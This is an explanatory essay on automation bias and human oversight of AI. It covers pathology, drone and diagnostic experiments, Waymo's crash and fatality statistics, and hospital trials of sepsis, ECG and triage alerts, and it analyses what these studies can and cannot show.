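*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested how a time limit affected 28 pathology experts who had no emergency to deal with. Most had more than 15 years' experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. In each session, they had only ten seconds per image for half of the images. One method of DNA testing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the correct side of that threshold.

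Of 560 estimates made with the AI, 38 (about 7%) replaced a right answer with a wrong one that matched the AI's, and 29 replaced a wrong answer with a right one. By this measure, the AI led to slightly more mistakes than corrections. But it also reduced the typical error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without a time limit and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. An AI can therefore improve average accuracy while causing mistakes at the point where an error matters most.

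People followed wrong advice as often with the time limit as without it, 19 times each. Their estimates in these cases were further from the truth with the limit, by an average of 27.8 points compared with 19.4, but with so few cases that difference could be chance. There is better evidence that people relied on the AI more when rushed. On a scale from 0 for ignoring its estimate to 1 for adopting it, they averaged 0.54 with the limit and 0.48 without, a statistically significant difference. More experienced experts relied on it less.

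No group repeated the task without AI, so some answers may have changed only because people don't always judge the same image the same way twice. The time pressure came from a countdown, while in a real laboratory it usually comes from the number of cases waiting.

### One option left

Designers sometimes respond to human error by restricting what the human can do. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a self-flying delivery drone. In each of ten videos, the drone ran into a problem such as bad weather or a broken propeller. The overseer had ten seconds to study the situation and up to seven more to choose an action. The screen showed six actions, and software had greyed out none, two, four or five of them as unsafe, depending on the group.

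People saved the drone more often and decided faster when the software left them only one action. The design more or less guaranteed this, because in the first nine rounds the remaining action was always the right one. Cutting the choice from six actions to four or two brought no significant improvement.

In the last round every action led to a crash, and the researchers then asked participants who was responsible. People with one option felt less responsible than those with two, four or six, and there were no significant differences among those three groups. The people with one option did not hold the software's developer more responsible instead. *Give Me a Choice* (2024), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that they also felt less autonomous, but no less motivated.

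Feeling less responsible might make an overseer careless, but the experiment did not test that. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, so the people who felt less responsible for it were in a sense judging their role more accurately.

Participants could also reject every option, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions. Faas and colleagues call the ability to reject every option a "pseudo-choice", because doing nothing could not save the drone. They warn that designers could add such choices to make people feel responsible without giving them real control.

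### The reliability trap

A more reliable machine may leave the person checking it less prepared for its failures. Someone who checks an unreliable machine finds mistakes regularly, which gives them practice and a reason to keep looking. If the machine improves, mistakes become rare and checking starts to feel like a waste of time. A reviewer who sees 100 cases a day from a system that is wrong once in 1,000 cases will see an error about every ten working days.

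A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% and 20% correctly. Every radiologist saw the ten correct suggestions first, however, so the study can't show how much of their trust came from that early accuracy.

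The overall effect on safety depends on how quickly checking gets worse. If a machine makes errors at rate *e* and the checker catches a share *c* of them, the rate of errors that get through is:

*e* × (1 − *c*)

Suppose a machine makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and its checker catches 80% of them, so ten get through. An improved version makes only 20 errors, but the checker has relaxed and catches 20% of them, so 16 get through and patients are in more danger even though the machine is more accurate. But if engineers reduce the errors to five, patients are safer than they were at the start even if the checker catches none. The danger from relaxed checking is therefore greatest when a machine is accurate enough that people check it less carefully but still makes many serious mistakes.

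Deferring to a very reliable machine may also be rational. Suppose the machine is right 99% of the time and the checker 90%, their mistakes are unrelated, and there are only two possible answers. They would disagree in about 108 of 1,000 cases. The machine would be right in 99 of those and the checker in nine, so a checker who always overruled the machine would add far more errors than they removed. However, a checker who never overruled it would have no effect on the decisions.

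A checker is useful only if they can recognise the nine cases. They might have information the machine lacks, such as that the patient has just changed colour or that a building has a playground. Telling people to be vigilant doesn't give them that information. None of these experiments lasted long enough to show whether people lose the ability to recognise such cases after months of agreeing with a machine.

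### Does the checker add anything?

Some experiments compare a person using AI with the same AI working alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found that access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well alone. *AI Consilium* (2026), a study of AI second opinions in medicine, summarises two later trials. In one, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better than doctors without it but took longer. In the other, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave its opinion before or after the doctors gave theirs. Doctors using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

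Meta-analyses, which pool many studies, have similarly mixed results. One by Wang and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* also cites, found that doctors using language models did better on average than doctors without them on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied widely, and many of the studies had a substantial risk of bias. Rosbach and colleagues cite an older meta-analysis in which wrong advice from medical software made an incorrect judgement 26% more likely.

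These results support giving doctors AI advice more clearly than they support requiring a doctor to approve the AI's decisions. But most of the trials used written cases, in which somebody had already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts. A doctor on a ward has to gather those facts and may notice that one is wrong, so comparisons based on written cases leave out much of what a human could contribute.

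### Training, warnings and better screens

The best direct test of a remedy is *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). In this study, 72 doctors with AI training received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT, three of which contained planted errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with an accuracy score and a coloured traffic light for each case, both based on the average of three other language models. This group's diagnostic scores were 7.6 points higher than those of doctors who saw only the recommendations.

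The true benefit could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. Doctors received the general figure and the case-by-case warning together, so nobody can tell which of them helped. Other language models may also have detected the planted errors more easily than they would natural errors, because several models might make the same natural error. If they did, the light would give a reassuring signal when a doctor most needed a warning, and doctors who had learned to rely on it might check even less.

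The evidence for training is weaker. All 44 doctors in the earlier trial had taken a 20-hour course in AI, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no untrained group, so it is unclear whether the course reduced the damage. The West Point results are more hopeful, because they show that people can adjust their trust when given honest information about a system's reliability. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested as when told that testing was still under way.

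Explanations have a poor record of helping people catch an AI's mistakes. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and pictures explaining the AI's reasoning did not remove the effect. It also cites a study in which explanations that contained errors still made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis. The dermatologists' response to citations fits this pattern. An explanation helps if it gives people a quick way to find the mistake, but a plausible one can make the mistake more convincing.

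Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they see the advice, or showing it only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such design features reduced overtrust. Yet their own participants answered before the robot spoke, and the doctors in Pakistan could ignore ChatGPT altogether, and many of them still made mistakes. These features may have helped a little, but neither study included a version without them for comparison.

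### From simulations to hospitals and wars

The error rates in these experiments are a poor guide to how often people will miss a machine's mistakes at work. The researchers made wrong advice common so that they could study it, and in several experiments about half of the advice was wrong. Real systems in hospitals should be wrong far less often. Participants who noticed the errors may have become more suspicious than a doctor with a dependable system would be, in which case the danger is greater than these results suggest. But doctors at work can order another test or ask a colleague, which many participants could not do.

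The lack of real victims could also distort the results in either direction. People may try harder when a life depends on them, or they may panic and rely too heavily on the machine. Holbrook and colleagues showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage done by a drone strike, and the participants said they took the task seriously. That makes carelessness a less likely explanation, but pictures do not reproduce the fear of a crew who believe a fighter is about to attack their ship. None of these experiments tested serving officers working through a long list of targets while a commander waited for the result.

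Evidence from working clinics is scarce. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which a chatbot helped prepare for patients' appointments with specialists. The researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had this help from those of doctors who didn't, and they took this as strong evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the AI's assessments. This is reassuring for routine care, but the analysis did not test whether doctors would catch a serious error, and a doctor can copy one bad suggestion without changing the general character of their notes.

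The safest finding to generalize is that wrong advice can make people abandon right answers, because this effect appears in groups ranging from students to experienced pathologists. The experiments are much less informative about people who assume nothing is wrong because a machine gives no warning. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure this, and the other studies also focused on visible advice. Such assumptions may have been part of the problem at Minab, where some staff reportedly expected the software to flag outdated intelligence.

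Organisations could safely measure how often reviewers miss a machine's wrong advice and how often they miss a problem it failed to flag. Airport security software already inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage to test whether screeners notice them. A hospital could add fictional cases with both kinds of error to a reviewer's workload and remove them before they affected any patient. The hospital would learn how many errors the reviewer catches, and the reviewer would get regular practice at finding errors that the machine seldom makes.

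## Road data: do self-driving cars kill fewer people than drivers do?

A driverless robotaxi has nobody aboard to correct its mistakes, so its crash record mostly reflects the software's own driving. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest such service in the United States. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The cars can request advice from a remote human in confusing situations, but the software does the driving.

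Waymo reports that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 82% fewer crashes causing any injury and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian. The 95% reduction works out to about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Luck greatly affects a count that small, but even nine crashes, roughly the top of the 95% confidence interval, would be about 85% below the human figure. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if there is a police report, and some reports are missing, so the true count may be higher. With three more serious crashes, the reduction would still be about 90%.

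### Making the comparison fair

Until 2025, federal rules required robotaxi companies to report even trivial bumps, while many human drivers don't report minor crashes. Comparing all reported crashes would therefore make robotaxis look much worse than they are. Waymo focuses on crashes that injured someone or set off an air bag, which drivers are less likely to leave unreported. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes still go unreported, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to compensate. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo makes no such adjustment for serious-injury or air-bag crashes, which if anything favours human drivers.

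A fair comparison also has to count the same thing for self-driving cars and human drivers. A collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded about 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so comparing its rate with the 1.9 figure would make human drivers look over 40% safer than they are. Total crash counts can also mislead. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), accidents involving Waymos in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company added cars, while its crash rate per mile fell.

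These comparisons include every crash a Waymo was in, whoever caused it. Counting only crashes that were the robotaxi's fault would make it look safer than it is, because a car that stops abruptly can lead other people to crash. Fault still helps explain the numbers, though. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an air bag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Only one involved a moving Waymo hitting someone when it might have been partly responsible. Most of the Waymos' other possible mistakes involved stopping in a bad place or for too long. Once, a Waymo that was not supposed to use freeways stopped in a lane just past an entrance ramp. An SUV swerving around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below.

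Waymo wrote the crash reports behind that review, and company accounts can mislead readers about who hit whom. For *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify such reports from every US operator. Data on where the vehicles made contact showed that the self-driving car struck the other vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified only seven of these from the companies' descriptions. Jang therefore used the contact data to study rear-end crashes. In the more serious ones, self-driving cars hit the vehicle in front about an eighth as often as they were hit from behind, whereas for human drivers the two are equally common.

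### Independent checks

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that car insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports of 736 self-driving crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers in the same cities (plausible range 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. Waymos hit the car in front 91% less often than human drivers did, and other cars hit them from behind about 40% less often, although the second difference could be chance. So even if Waymos brake oddly, this has not given them an unusually high rate of rear-end crashes.

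The size of the benefit depends heavily on which streets count as comparable. Waymo gives more weight to human crashes in the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, which tend to be dense and risky. Teoh and colleagues used whole urban areas. Both comparisons leave out freeways. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

| City | Waymo's cars | Human drivers, according to Waymo | Human drivers, according to Teoh and colleagues |
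|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 1.33 |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 1.73 |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 1.42 |

In San Francisco, Waymo's estimate of the human injury rate is more than five times the IIHS estimate. The injury rate for Waymo's cars is 90% below the first estimate but only about 47% below the second. The lower human estimates probably make drivers look safer than they are, because they omit unreported crashes and include quieter suburbs. They also cover earlier years. Even compared with these lower estimates, Waymo's rate is roughly half the human rate or less in all four cities.

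Part of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars, which have no one inside to hurt, rather than from driving skill. About half the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty. Jang calculated that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap between driverless and human-driven cars in the share of crashes that cause injuries. Waymo replies that air bags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes setting off an air bag also fell by 82%.

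Critics cited in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) also object that Waymo's cars are new and full of sensors, while many human drivers have old cars, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. The insurer Swiss Re tested something close to this with Waymo, using insurance claims over 25 million miles. The age of the human-driven cars evidently accounts for little of the difference, since Waymo reports that its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the average human-driven car and 90% fewer than those from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

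Teoh and colleagues had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures, which have no independent check. The 68% difference would disappear only if Waymo had overstated its miles about threefold, which seems unlikely. Other US companies publish few or no mileage figures, so outsiders cannot calculate their crash rates. The Chinese service Apollo Go announced in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million driverless miles, but Understanding AI notes that China's government releases no public data on the service's crashes.

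### Why deaths are hard to count

About 1.1 to 1.4 people die per 100 million miles driven on American roads, a range that has hardly changed since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). A self-driving fleet therefore has to drive a very long distance before an absence of deaths is good evidence of safety.

If a fleet's true death rate is *r* per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without a death is about e^(−*rn*). That chance falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3. A fleet that has driven 3/*r* miles without a death can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that its rate is below *r*. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this to a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

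3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would have needed 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Waymo drove about 50 million miles between April and June 2026, and at that pace it would cover the same distance in less than a year and a half.

Waymo's total is now almost 275 million miles, but the formula applies only if nobody has died. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* describes the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless car, in San Francisco in January 2025. The empty Waymo had stopped at a red light and was not at fault. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man died in Dallas in August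 2026, after the period Waymo's figures cover, when a car hit him and knocked him into a Waymo.

A fair comparison has to count such deaths for human drivers as well. Teoh and colleagues found that human drivers in Waymo's cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million. This is higher than the national death rate partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash. At that rate, we would expect about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. If Waymo's cars were involved in only two, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time. That is encouraging but just short of the usual 95% standard, and one more fatal crash would raise the figure to about 15%. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to report deaths separately. The absence of deaths in the IIHS study is even weaker evidence, because human drivers would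 also have gone 50 million miles without a fatal crash about a third of the time.

The case that Waymo's cars kill fewer people therefore depends mainly on the large fall in serious injuries. It is reasonable to expect deaths to fall too, since the cars do not speed and have no driver who could be drunk or looking at a phone. The inference would fail if driverless cars had rare but exceptionally deadly faults of their own.

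### Failures that crash rates miss

US drivers must stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In 2025 a Waymo in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus, close to children who were getting off. Waymo's recall report, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), says that some cars stopped for a bus but drove on before its signals had ended. Waymo finished the software update on 17 November 2025. NHTSA has since found that most of the incidents it identified happened after the update, and in November 2026 it opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. Schools in Austin documented 19 violations, including one in which a car moved off while a student was crossing, according to Khaleej Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no citations since March. Illegally passing a bus affects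 a crash rate only if the car hits something, so even a very low rate could conceal a serious danger to children.

The published comparisons also exclude freeways, where Waymo began carrying the public in November 2025. A year later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three had entered a closed construction area and another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. Waymo had already recalled nearly 3,900 cars in June for failing to recognise construction zones and ramp closures. The company points out that the construction-zone incidents caused no collisions or injuries. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another recall, of cars that might slow down for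 a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop.

A robotaxi can do harm at an emergency without hitting anyone. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* reports that Waymos repeatedly blocked emergency vehicles in San Francisco. If a patient died because a blocked ambulance arrived late, these crash statistics would not include the death. FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways* reports that a Waymo drove through a police standoff in Los Angeles while officers had their guns drawn.

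A car's actions after a collision can matter as much as how it drove before. In San Francisco in 2023, a human-driven car threw a woman into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked and stopped on top of her, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise stopped its driverless service that month and lost its California permits. In Arizona in 2025, a teenager climbed out of a moving Waymo, which ran over his foot and stayed on it for more than eight minutes until rescuers lifted the car. Pulling over and staying put are both sensible rules after most crashes, but each can injure someone trapped under the car, so the car must detect where the person is to choose correctly.

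Software also lets many cars fail at once. In April 2026 Apollo Go's robotaxis stopped across Wuhan, some on freeways, and several crashes seem to have followed. Human drivers make more mistakes in total, but they don't all make the same one at once. A fleet's average safety record is a poor predictor of such an event.

### Cars that still need a driver

Waymo's results don't apply to driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a person watches the road, ready to take over. On 22 October 2026 a Tesla on a freeway in Vallejo, California, killed a 71-year-old man who had walked into its path. Its driver told police the car was in "full self-driving" mode. The Los Angeles Times' *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway* (2026) reports that the car was travelling at about 70 miles per hour, and that dashboard video shows it braking and swerving.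 This early account doesn't establish whether the software or the driver braked and swerved, or whether an attentive driver could have avoided the man.

That uncertainty also affects the statistics. When a driver takes over and prevents a crash, the system's record makes its software look safer than it is. When the driver has stopped paying attention, as the operator in Tempe had, a crash may mean that both the driver and the software failed. People also tend to use these systems on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a low crash rate may be partly due to the roads. IIHS warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that supervising such a system is monotonous and that many drivers trust it too much. A human backup can also cause a crash. In Atlanta in January 2026, the safety driver of a May Mobility car fell asleep with a hand resting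 on the steering wheel. The car could not steer, and it hit a fire hydrant.

### How safe is safe enough?

Some people would deploy driverless cars as soon as they are slightly safer than human drivers, since each year of delay leads to more deaths. Waymo cites a RAND study that modelled this choice and found that deploying earlier would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer cars. Whether earlier deployment is better depends on how the technology develops in the meantime.

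Suppose a city has 100 road deaths a year and driverless cars could take over a tenth of its driving. Cars that are 10% safer than people would save one life a year, and cars that are 90% safer would save nine. If the better cars will be ready in five years whatever the city does, allowing the first cars now saves five lives. If experience on the road makes the better cars ready a year sooner, early deployment saves another eight. But if a death caused by an early car leads the city to ban all driverless cars for the first year in which the better ones are ready, nine people die whom the better cars would have saved, more than the five the early cars saved. Cruise's withdrawal shows that one accident can end a company's driverless service, though Waymo continued to expand.

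The example also assumes the city knows that the first cars are 10% safer, but it almost certainly could not know this about deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 25 billion miles before a 10% reduction could typically be distinguished from chance. Human drivers would have caused about 271 deaths over that distance, and the fleet about 27 fewer. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would need only about 460 million miles, over which we would expect one death instead of five. Another advantage of waiting for a large improvement is therefore that people can confirm it much sooner. Injuries are common enough to reveal smaller improvements, but they are evidence about deaths only if the two fall together.

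Others think beating the average driver is the wrong test. Robert Sumwalt, a former NTSB chair, says in CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025) that self-driving cars need "to be held to a higher standard". Teoh and colleagues likewise say that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a car "safe", because the human average includes drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. A sober, careful person deciding whether to take a robotaxi should compare it with their own driving. By Waymo's figures, they would be safer driving themselves only if they had fewer than a fifth of the average driver's injury crashes. But a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis should compare them with all the drivers they would replace, including drunk drivers.

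The number of crashes also depends on whether robotaxis replace human driving or add to it. Waymo argues that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its service increased crashes, but this misapplies its own figures. If a robotaxi has 80% fewer crashes per mile, it can drive five miles for every human mile it replaces before crashes increase. A robotaxi trip that replaces a train journey removes no human driving, so it probably adds risk however well the car drives.

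A regulator can allow self-driving cars on some roads and ban them from others. In November California let Waymo's cars keep driving on the city streets where their record is strong, but banned them from freeways, where they kept entering construction zones and where the published comparisons contain no data. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has corrected the problem. The school-bus inquiry illustrates why a regulator should check such a correction on the road before accepting it.

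## Hospital trials and audits: when algorithms raise alarms and rank patients

Waymo's safety record comes from comparing its cars with people driving on other trips. Hospitals can make a fairer comparison by switching an algorithm on for randomly chosen patients and counting the deaths with and without it.

Some hospital algorithms warn of danger, such as a patient who may be about to deteriorate. Staff can ignore a false alarm, and the main harm is usually their lost time. Other algorithms determine who gets something scarce or costly, such as a donated liver or, according to a lawsuit over a program called nH Predict, continued nursing care. Moving one patient up a waiting list moves others down, so even a perfectly accurate ranking leaves some people worse off, and its designers have to choose which factors should raise a patient's rank.

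### Warnings that a patient may die

Some of the best evidence that an AI warning can save lives comes from a trial in Taiwan. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, tested a program that estimates a patient's risk of death from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The trial randomised 15,965 patients of 39 physicians. For one group, physicians received the AI's report, plus a warning message if the patient's risk score was in the top 5%. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in this group died, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference of about seven deaths per 1,000 patients.

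The result was only just statistically significant, since the data are compatible with anything from a 1% to a 30% reduction in the death rate. Deaths fell mainly among patients with high-risk ECGs. Those patients also received more intensive care when their physicians had the alerts, so the physicians apparently acted on the alerts. Lin and colleagues could not fully explain which part of that care made the difference. Cardiac deaths in the high-risk group fell from 2.4% to 0.2%, but if that group was about a tenth of all patients, this accounts for only about 30% of the total fall in deaths. Several of the researchers may profit if hospitals outside Taiwan's military system buy the program.

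A second trial used AI-read ECGs to find patients whose hearts pump weakly. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, 4.3% of patients in the AI group and 4.5% of the others died within 30 days, not a significant difference. Physicians ordered heart scans for 17.1% of the AI group and 17.3% of the others, so the AI evidently did not lead them to investigate more patients. *Predicting Patient Deterioration* reports a similarly disappointing result from an American trial of 19,116 patients. The system was good at identifying patients who would need intensive care or die, but sending its alerts to a nurse manager changed neither outcome.

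*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) tested a program that looks for signs that nurses are worried. Nurses record extra observations when something about a patient worries them, often before the standard measurements change. CONCERN turns these patterns into a green, yellow or red symbol on the patient list staff see when they log in. The trial, which *Nature Medicine* published in 2025, randomised 74 hospital units and covered 60,893 stays. Patients died in 181 of the 33,024 stays with the symbols and 265 of the 27,869 without them. NEJM Journal Watch gives the rates as 0.55% and 0.95%, or one death prevented for every 250 patients.

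That figure may exaggerate the benefit. The analysis followed each patient only until the first serious event, so it did not count the death of someone who was unexpectedly transferred to intensive care and died there. These transfers were 25% more frequent with CONCERN, so some deaths may have gone uncounted. But the system may also have saved lives by prompting earlier transfers. Counting every death in hospital would help to separate the two explanations.

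### Sepsis and the burden of false alarms

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Prompt treatment improves the odds of survival, so hundreds of hospitals have installed software to predict it. The best-known program comes from Epic Systems, which sells electronic record systems.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. The model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, but only 843 of these (12%) involved sepsis, and in most of those 843, clinicians had given antibiotics promptly anyway. The model flagged only 183 sepsis patients whose antibiotics were late, so staff would have had to assess 38 flagged patients to find one whom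 the alert might have helped.

Epic had reported much better results. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the company had counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore score well by flagging patients who clinicians already suspected had sepsis. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's accuracy at identifying high-risk patients fell from 87% to 53% (guessing would score 50%) when researchers used only data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

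Even a much better detector raises many false alarms when the condition is rare, as the Patriot crews of 2003 discovered. Suppose 2% of patients will develop sepsis, and a system flags 80% of them and correctly stays silent for 90% of everyone else. Among 1,000 patients, 20 will develop sepsis and 980 will not:

20 × 0.80 = 16 true alarms

980 × 0.10 = 98 false alarms

Only 16 of the 114 alarms (14%) are correct, and the system misses four of the 20 patients. If each alarm takes ten minutes to check, the 98 false ones use up more than 16 hours of staff time. A stricter threshold might halve the false alarms to 49 but catch only 12 of the patients.

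Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and by August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) covers 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version did better than the old one at every site. At an alert threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. But the model recalculates its score every 15 minutes, and unless a hospital silences repeat alerts, staff would get 21 to 35 alerts for each case that began within the next 12 hours.

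The 60% figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model cannot make reliable predictions for them. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model caught about 42% of the total there. The study did not measure whether the alerts prevented deaths. More than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

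TREWS, a system from Johns Hopkins University, has a more encouraging record. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that it raised 31,591 alerts in 469,419 hospital visits. Clinicians recorded assessments of 89% of the alerts and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those. By contrast, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. Nurses and intensive-care doctors helped design TREWS, and one hospital's version raised an alert only after a sign of organ damage.

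In five hospitals that used TREWS, septic patients were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were but did not assign fast and slow responses at random. Clinicians may respond fastest when the ward is quiet or the diagnosis is obvious, and those conditions may also help patients do better. The finding is stronger evidence for responding promptly to sepsis than for any benefit from the software.

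A large randomised trial in Saudi Arabia found that electronic sepsis alerts saved lives without using machine learning. The trial's 45 wards switched on the alert at different times, in random order. NEJM Journal Watch explains that the alert went to the nurse and the doctor when a patient met two of three simple criteria covering breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state. The hospitals trained staff to respond and expected them to acknowledge each alert. Solomon (2024), in *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*, reports that among 60,055 patients, fewer died in hospital within 90 days when the alert was on. A simple alert may therefore do more good than a sophisticated one if staff know how to respond to it.

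The random order mattered because hospital death rates often fall for other reasons. *Digital innovation in healthcare* examined the records of 718,000 patients in England's National Health Service (NHS). The odds of death were 5% to 12% lower after hospital groups introduced sepsis screening. After the researchers adjusted for earlier trends, the improvement remained significant in only two of the three groups that had introduced screening tools. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pooled 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. That result calls for the same caution, because pooling studies does not remove a bias that many of them share.

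### From a correct prediction to a life saved

An alert saves a life only if the patient is in danger, the clinicians don't already know it, they act in time and the treatment works. Suppose that in the example above, clinicians have already recognised 12 of the 16 patients whom the system correctly flags. They act on half of the other four alerts, and earlier treatment saves one patient in ten. The number of lives saved per 1,000 patients is:

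20 × 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.2

A detector that caught every case would raise this figure only from 0.2 to 0.25, while persuading staff to act on every useful alert would double it to 0.4. Tests on past records typically measure how many cases a system catches and how many false alarms it raises, which leaves three of the five numbers unknown. They also leave out the harm from unnecessary treatment and from false alarms drawing attention away from other patients.

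Past records can mislead even about detection. They show how patients fared with the care they received, so a group that doctors reliably rescue can look as if it was never in much danger. Once a hospital starts using a system, the alerts also affect the records. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. They warn that an alert could prompt those orders and so appear correct. Doctors may also follow a wrong alert, as they followed the errors planted in ChatGPT's output in the Pakistani trial.

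### Emergency triage

In emergency department triage, staff judge who is in danger and then decide who waits. Most research on AI triage concerns detecting danger rather than ranking patients. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, a meta-analysis by Ashour, Sami and colleagues (2026), was designed mainly to measure how well such systems diagnose and predict.

Boğa (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management*, randomised 18,000 adults in Istanbul equally among an AI-supported triage system and two standard ones. Boğa reports that the odds of dying in the emergency department were 61% lower with the AI than with the Manchester Triage System, a widely used set of rules, and that complications fell from 10.25% to 4.42%.

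It is hard to believe that changing the order of a queue had an effect this large. If the published margin of error comes from a simple comparison of two groups of 6,000, roughly 6% of the Manchester patients must have died in the emergency department. In the four US health systems that tested Epic's new model, between 0.4% and 1.6% of emergency and hospital patients died at any point in their stay. Another team should repeat the trial before a hospital relies on the result.

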